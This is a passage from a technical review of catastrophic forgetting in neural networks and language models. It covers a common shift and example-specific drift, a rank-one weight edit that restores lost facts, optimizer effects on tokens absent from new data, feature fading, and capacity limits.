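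Separating erased examples from unreachable ones requires results for individual examples, because averages can be misleading. Trivedi and Melwani's network classified 54.8% of the first task's test images correctly, and later none. With a new output layer it got 41.5% right, but these may not be the same images. If the two sets of correct answers are unrelated, only 41.5% of the lost answers came back. The published recovery figure of 76% is the upper limit, reached only if the network had originally classified correctly every image that the new layer got right. The biography experiment is less ambiguous because the model started with nearly every answer right.

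Scoring hidden and erased examples together makes forecasts look worse than they are. Suppose a model answers 200 old questions correctly and then loses 40, of which 30 are hidden and 10 erased. Forecast H flags 50 answers, including all the hidden ones and none of the erased. Forecast E flags 20 different answers, including all the erased ones. Against all 40 losses, H has an F1 score of 0.67 and E has 0.33. H scores 0.75 against the hidden losses alone, and E scores 0.67 against the erased losses alone. Flagging 50 answers at random would score about 0.2 against all 40 losses.

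| Forecast | Scored on the kind it predicts | Scored on all 40 lost answers |
|---|---|---|
| H (hidden answers) | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| E (erased answers) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Either forecast flags the answer | | 0.73 |

Forecast E finds every erased answer but looks barely useful when scored on all 40 losses. The forecast would have scored zero if the experiment had stopped before anything was erased. A single formula fitted to all 40 losses would mostly predict hidden answers, which outnumber erased ones three to one. Jin and Ren, like Sheng and Lu, scored their forecasts against one list of lost answers, so some of the error they report may come from mixing hidden and erased answers.

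An engineer can tell erased examples from those that are only out of reach by extending the test that Zheng and colleagues used. The engineer splits the old examples in half, briefly trains a separate copy of the updated model on each half, and tests each copy on the other half. A forgotten example counts as out of reach if the copy that wasn't retrained on it gets it right, and as erased otherwise. These labels are reliable only if training on one half doesn't teach the model the answers to the other, which is true of invented birthdays but not of photographs of cats.

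Labeling forgotten examples as erased or out of reach would also change what to store for replay. If an answer is only out of reach, replaying other old examples of the same kind may be enough to bring it back. An erased answer has to be stored, unless the network can relearn it from something else in the store.

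## What changes inside the network when examples are lost?

When training changes a network's weights, it also changes the internal representation of every old example. Researchers have recently split this change into a *common shift*, which all the old examples share, and an *example-specific drift*, which is the rest of each example's change. In the clearest experiments, the common shift hid old answers quickly and then partly reversed, while the drift damaged them slowly and did not reverse.

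### A collapse that reverses itself

Palit and colleagues trained a small transformer on statements about 4,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. They randomly split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves, and used one half for the 2,000 people in set A and the other for the 2,000 in set B. Once the model recalled both sets perfectly, they trained it on 500 new people without replaying any of the earlier statements.

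When the new people took their answers from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily. When the new people came from a set called B′, whose answers all came from the half that B uses, recall of B stayed mostly intact, but recall of A *collapsed* to 12% within about 50 steps, when the model had learned only 38% of the new facts. Recall of A then partly *recovered* as the model learned the rest, although A never appeared in the training data again. Finally it *eroded*, reaching 29% after 1,200 steps.

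This transformer had no feedforward layers, which language models normally have. In a version that included them, recall of A fell to 53% by step 30, recovered to 93%, and then declined to 75%.

The model still retained most of A when its accuracy on A was lowest. For 86% of the facts, the correct answer still had the highest logit among the answers in its own half, so most of the errors occurred because an answer from the other half had a higher logit.

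### A small model of memory

To explain the three phases, Palit and colleagues built a two-layer network that stores each fact as a key (the question) and a value (the answer). The key of fact $i$ is

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;e_i,$$

where $\mu$ is the same for every fact, $e_i$ is a random direction that belongs to fact $i$ alone, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. Questions about birthplaces, for instance, use similar wording and differ mainly in the name. The first layer turns a key into a hidden state, $h_i = W_1k_i$. A normalisation step rescales this state to a fixed length, as transformers also do, and the second layer turns the result into one logit per answer.

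Let $\delta_b$ be the gradient of the loss on new fact $b$ with respect to its hidden state. A gradient step on that fact changes $W_1$ by $-\eta\,\delta_b k_b^\top$, which moves the hidden state of an old fact $a$ by $-\eta\,(k_b\cdot k_a)\,\delta_b$. Random directions in a large space are nearly at right angles, so $k_b\cdot k_a$ is close to $\alpha$ for every pair of facts. Averaged over the new facts, every old state therefore moves at about the same rate,

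$$\dot h_a \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the mean of the new errors.

This mean is large only if the new errors have something in common. The model has learned answers from both halves, so its guesses about an unfamiliar person spread over both. All the answers in B′ lie in one half, so every new error includes a push towards that half. The shift raises that half's logits for every old fact, and they overtake the logits of the correct answers for the facts of A. It does little harm to the facts of B, whose answers lie in the favoured half.

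If the new answers come from both halves, the old states still move together almost as far, but the push towards either half is about a tenth as strong, and recall declines only gradually.

The collapse comes early because a shared error adds up over all the new facts. It enters every hidden state with weight $\alpha$, while the error of a single new fact enters its own state with weight $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of new facts. In the simulations, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $n = 128$, so the shared error's weight is 64 times larger.

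### Why the shift retreats and the drift does not

Normalisation fixes the length of each hidden state, so when the common part grows, the part specific to the individual fact shrinks. Suppose the two parts are at right angles and normalisation scales the state to length 1. If the individual part has length 1 and the common part length 3 before normalisation, the individual part has length $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32, afterwards. If the common part's original length falls to 1, the individual part's normalised length rises to about 0.71.

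At first, shrinking the individual parts helps the model with the new facts, because those parts point confidently to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, their individual parts point to the right answers and the common part gets in the way. Gradient descent then reduces the common part in the new states, and in the old ones too, because the same weights produce both. Palit and colleagues derive an approximate equation for the length $s$ of the common shift:

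$$\dot s = \alpha\sqrt d\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\,\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\,\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}.$$

$d$ is the number of dimensions and $\sigma$ is the length of the individual part. The term $\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ measures how much the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, and $\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ measures the same for the individual parts. The shared direction can move predictions to the correct half of the answers but cannot separate the answers within that half, so $\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ soon falls to about zero. From then on, the sign of $\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ determines whether the shift grows or shrinks, and $\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ becomes positive as the model learns the new facts.

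Without normalisation the equation reduces to $\dot s = \alpha\,\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}$. Nothing pulls the shift back, and in the simulations the collapse was permanent.

The timing of the transformer's collapse fits this explanation. Changing the learning rate and batch size moved the bottom of the collapse from step 34 to step 100, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. This percentage depends on the number of new facts. With 125 new people instead of 500, recall of A began to return only when the model had learned 89% of the new facts, though the collapse was shallower.

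The drift follows a different equation. For old fact $a$, the displacement that it doesn't share with the others changes at the rate

$$\dot\varepsilon_a = -\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha}}{n}\sum_b k_b\cdot(e_a - \bar e)\;\delta_b,$$

where $\bar e$ is the average of the old facts' individual directions. The products in the sum are small and vary in sign. No term depends on how far the fact has already drifted, so nothing pulls it back, and the drift goes on for as long as the new facts produce errors.

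### Removing the shift

The shift accompanies the collapse, and Palit and colleagues tested whether it also causes it by removing the shift. In the transformer, they computed how the logits of A's facts had changed since the start of fine-tuning, averaged the changes over all the facts about the same attribute, and subtracted the average. The collapse disappeared, leaving only a slow decline. When they kept only the average change, the drift disappeared, and the collapse and recovery remained but were shallower. This suggests that the shift brings many facts close to being lost and the drift then causes their loss.

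Subtracting the average helps diagnose the problem but isn't a practical repair, because it requires the old questions and the original logits. For OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, the researchers used an edit that needs only the weights from before and after fine-tuning. From each of the 112 weight matrices in the model's layers, they subtracted the rank-one matrix that captures as much of the change since fine-tuning began as possible. As a control, they subtracted a random rank-one matrix of the same size.

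They tracked 422 well-known facts, 87% of which the model recalled at the start. One set of new facts described invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages, and the other named the manufacturers of real products that the model did not know. None of the new answers began with the same token as an old one.

| New facts | Training step | Old facts recalled, no edit | Strongest direction removed | Random direction removed | New facts recalled, before → after the edit |
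|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% → 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% → 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% → 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% → 66% |

The edit restored most of the lost answers, although the removed direction accounted for only about 15% of the squared size of a typical change. Removing the random direction had no effect.

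The edit also made the model worse on the new facts, so it might merely have taken the model back to an earlier stage of training. Palit and colleagues checked this for the real products by comparing the edited and unedited models when they knew the same share of the new facts. At 34%, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited model recalled 73%. At 66%, the gap was smaller, 79% against 72%.

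Without the edit, the old answers came back only partly after training on invented people. With real products, recall of the old answers kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's type hints at its manufacturer, as a car model hints at a carmaker. The shared direction would then remain useful for choosing among the new answers, so training would never remove it. But the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways, and this was the only pretrained model they tested. They describe their two-layer model as deliberately extreme and expect recovery through normalisation to be weaker on real data.

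Hidekel and Raviv also found that they could prevent much of the forgetting by penalising changes in the old outputs only along the few directions in which those outputs move most easily. In networks that learned handwritten digits two classes at a time, with one output layer for all ten classes, the penalty cut the average drop in accuracy on old tasks from 99.6 to 11.3 percentage points. It reduced change in the protected directions by a factor of about 150 and left change in the others as large as before. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it cut the drop only from 85.8 to 51.6 points.

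### Which old facts each process picks out

If the common shift were the only change, we could forecast whether an old fact is lost from how far its correct answer leads the strongest answer in the region where the new answers lie, and how far the shift raises that region. But the drift also changes the lead, by an amount that differs from fact to fact. In this invented example, the shift cuts every lead by 6 at the bottom of the collapse and by 1 after long training.

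| Old fact | Lead before training | Drift at the bottom | Lead at the bottom | Drift after long training | Lead after long training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Q | 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| R | 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | −0.5 |

Testing at the bottom of the collapse would show only P as forgotten, and testing at the end would show only R. A predictor trained on one of these results would do badly on the other.

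The two-layer model may also explain why similarity measures predict losses so poorly. Palit and colleagues drew the keys of A and B in the same way, and with their settings the product of an old key and a new one is typically within about 0.08 of 0.5. A measure based on keys alone would therefore give A and B almost the same risk of being forgotten. Yet recall of A fell to 17% while B was largely retained, because of differences in their answers. This may partly explain the near-zero correlations Jin and Ren found, though their old examples were passages of general text, not separate facts.

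The drift should pull each old fact towards the answers of the new facts with the most similar keys. Palit and colleagues tested this only in the two-layer model, and only for facts the model already got wrong. The wrong answer was twice as likely to match the answer of the new fact with the closest key as that of a random new fact. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the 16 answers in the new facts' half, they would match a random new fact about 6% of the time and the one with the closest key about 12%, so most wrong answers would have some other source.

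This test measures which wrong answer the model gives, not which facts it loses. Palit and colleagues did not rank the old facts by their closeness to new ones and check whether the closest were lost first. For the transformer and OLMo, they reported recall for whole sets of facts, so the claim that drift determines which examples are lost remains a prediction of the theory.

### Random drift

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) also found fast suppression followed by slow damage, but they explain the damage differently. They pretrained transformers on strings from an artificial grammar in which each symbol has several interchangeable forms, then fine-tuned them on strings that omitted half of those forms. The models soon almost stopped producing the omitted forms. But for orders of magnitude longer, they still represented an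 omitted form in the same way as its synonyms and could use it as context to predict the next symbol.

To find the cause of the slow damage, Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate. They trained with Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient so that every step has a length of roughly the learning rate $\eta$. After $t$ steps, a weight has moved by about $\eta t$ if the steps all go in the same direction, and by about $\eta\sqrt t$ if their signs are random. Cutting the learning rate to a third therefore means that moving a weight a given distance takes 3 times as many steps in the first case and 9 times as many in the second. Suppression of the deleted forms followed the first pattern, and loss of the representations followed the second.

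Luo and colleagues then changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down forms the model had already suppressed. The representations still decayed on the same schedule, so continued suppression was not the cause. A penalty that pulled the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed the decay and could prevent it.

A transformer trained on English and French gave similar results. Well before step 100 of fine-tuning on English alone, it had largely stopped writing French, but its representations of French text decayed only afterwards. Before they decayed, it could relearn French almost at once, and after that it relearned much more slowly. In two larger models for writing code, this delay between losing the output and losing the representations appeared only in some cases.

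If similarity to the new facts drives the slow damage, two runs on the same new data should erode much the same old examples, whereas if random noise drives it, the runs may erode different ones. Both explanations could be true, since Palit and colleagues added new facts, while Luo and colleagues only removed some of what the model had learned.

### Words that the new data never use

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) locate much of the damage in the output layer, which Palit and colleagues' edit does not change. A language model has a separate set of output weights for each token. If a token never appears in the new text, training only pushes its logit down, as it does to the old classes' logits in classifier drift.

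These pushes are tiny, but Adam enlarges them. Ignoring a separate term that shrinks large weights, each step is

$$-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon},$$

where $\hat m$ is the weight's average recent gradient, $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is an estimate of the gradient's typical size, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If the gradient is steadily $10^{-7}$ and $\epsilon$ is the usual $10^{-8}$, the step is 91% of $\eta$, almost the same as for a gradient a thousand times larger. With $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, it is only 0.1% of $\eta$.

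Han and colleagues trained models on Korean text and measured how much the models' loss rose on old material, such as English and code. Freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients, which belong mainly to tokens rare in the new text, prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five models without reducing learning. Freezing the same number of weights in the inner layers prevented 0.4% to 12%. Raising $\epsilon$ for the output layer alone prevented 39% to 68% in seven models with up to 12 billion weights. The method failed in an eighth model, the smallest, because its old abilities collapsed completely at the learning rate that was best for the new text.

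After training, Han and colleagues subtracted the change shared by the output weights of the absent tokens, which recovered at most 4.6% of the forgetting. But in OLMo 2 1B, removing one direction from the inner layers brought back most of the lost facts. Both results may be right, because the experiments differ in many ways. OLMo learned a few hundred to a thousand short biographies, while Han and colleagues' models were trained on 40 million tokens in a language that uses different words. When Han and colleagues trained on English instructions instead, freezing the output layer prevented under 3% of the forgetting in models with separate input and output weights, and most of the damage was in the inner layers.

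On this account, an old passage should be more at risk if many of its words are missing from the new text. Han and colleagues calculated the share of such words for whole collections of text. In each of three models, this share correctly ranked mathematics, code and Korean by how much forgetting they caused. A random ranking of three collections would be correct one time in six, however, and this ranking doesn't cover individual passages. Jin and Ren's similar measure, based on shared words, had almost no relation to which passages their model forgot.

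### Features that fade or overlap

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe forgetting through *features*, the recurring patterns that a network detects, such as fur or grass. They assume that a layer's activity is a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by how strongly its pattern is present:

$$a(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i.$$

A layer often has more features than units, so the vectors cannot all be at right angles. The *allocated capacity* of a feature measures how far it has a direction to itself:

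$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j(\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2}.$$

Two features with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a capacity of 1. If training rotates the second to (0.6, 0.8), the capacity of the first falls to 1/1.36, or 0.74. If the first vector then shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.41. Masip and colleagues call the first kind of damage *overlap* and the second *fading*. A third kind, *readout misalignment*, occurs when a vector moves but later layers still read the old direction. Realigning the readout can repair this if the feature has kept its capacity.

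They studied a simple model that adds up its features and reads the sum with one set of weights $w$ per task. Training on a new task B changes each feature vector by

$$\Delta\phi_i = -\eta\,c_i\,w_B, \qquad c_i = \mathbb{E}_{B}\left[(\hat y - y)\,f_i(x)\right],$$

where $\hat y - y$ is the error on a new example. (This is a shorter way of writing their formula.) A feature that never occurs in the new data does not move. The features most at risk are those that the new data activate but that mean something different in the new task, or nothing at all.

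Simulations with 80 features in 20 units were consistent with this. Forgetting was near zero when the tasks used different features. When the tasks shared all their features, the model lost 21% of its original performance if each feature meant the same in both tasks, 33% if the meanings were opposite, and 36% if the old features carried no information about the new task. Adding layers made forgetting worse. Giving each task more readouts also made it worse, because it left fewer directions in which a feature could stay unchanged.

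In a real network, the features must be estimated. Masip and colleagues trained a small image transformer on CIFAR-10, two classes at a time and with a separate output layer for each pair. They fitted a *crosscoder*, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features for all five stages of training. The five most important features of each task faded during later tasks, but their overlap barely increased. Building a new readout from the moved vectors restored accuracy on the first task but did little for the others, which also suggests fading. When the network had one output layer for all the classes, overlap seemed to matter more. These are preliminary results from one small network, and a different crosscoder might find different features.

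Masip and colleagues average every measure over features and tasks, and they make no forecast for individual pictures. But their simple model implies one. After one small step on task B, the output for an old example $x$ changes by

$$-\eta\,(w_A\cdot w_B)\sum_i c_i\,f_i(x).$$

Only $f_i(x)$ differs between old examples, so the features present in a picture determine how much its output changes. Suppose the new task activates a grass feature ($c = 0.5$) but never a floppy-ear feature ($c = 0$), and that $\eta\,(w_A\cdot w_B)$ is 1. The output for a dog on grass, with both features at 1, falls by 0.5, while the output for the same dog indoors doesn't change. This example is plausible because several of the image transformer's most important features for its first task seemed to respond to backgrounds such as asphalt and grass.

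### Is the network full?

A network that is at full capacity cannot store new information without losing some of the old. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 6 million weights holds at most about 3 megabytes. They pretrained such a model on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish, or about 17,000 tokens per weight, and compared it with a model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight.

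They then fine-tuned both models on Spanish. To limit forgetting, they had each original model generate text and penalised the fine-tuned version for changing its predictions on that text. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish, however strong the penalty was. Among models of different sizes pretrained to the same loss, the larger ones forgot less.

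When the model had enough capacity, self-generated text prevented nearly all the forgetting. A model with 2 million weights learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn, and kept every skill by rehearsing examples it generated. The penalty also almost eliminated the drop in scores on three general-knowledge tests when a 1-billion-weight Llama model learned Verilog, a language for designing computer chips.

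Marek and colleagues used model size and length of pretraining as stand-ins for stored information, but long pretraining may also make a model more sensitive to later updates in other ways. Most of their experiments used models with no more than 46 million weights. They also measured average loss, so the results put a lower limit on how much a full model must forget but don't show what it will lose.

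Many models forget long before they run out of capacity. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not. Its accuracy on other facts it already knew peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned the new ones. When it trained without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

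In another experiment, invented names that looked real, such as "Bergadena" for a city, caused forgetting that grew sharply with the number of new facts. Random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb42" caused almost none, even with a million new facts. Lack of space cannot explain that difference. In the two-layer memory model, a new fact with a random identifier has a key that shares little with the keys of old facts, so learning it hardly changes the old facts' hidden states.
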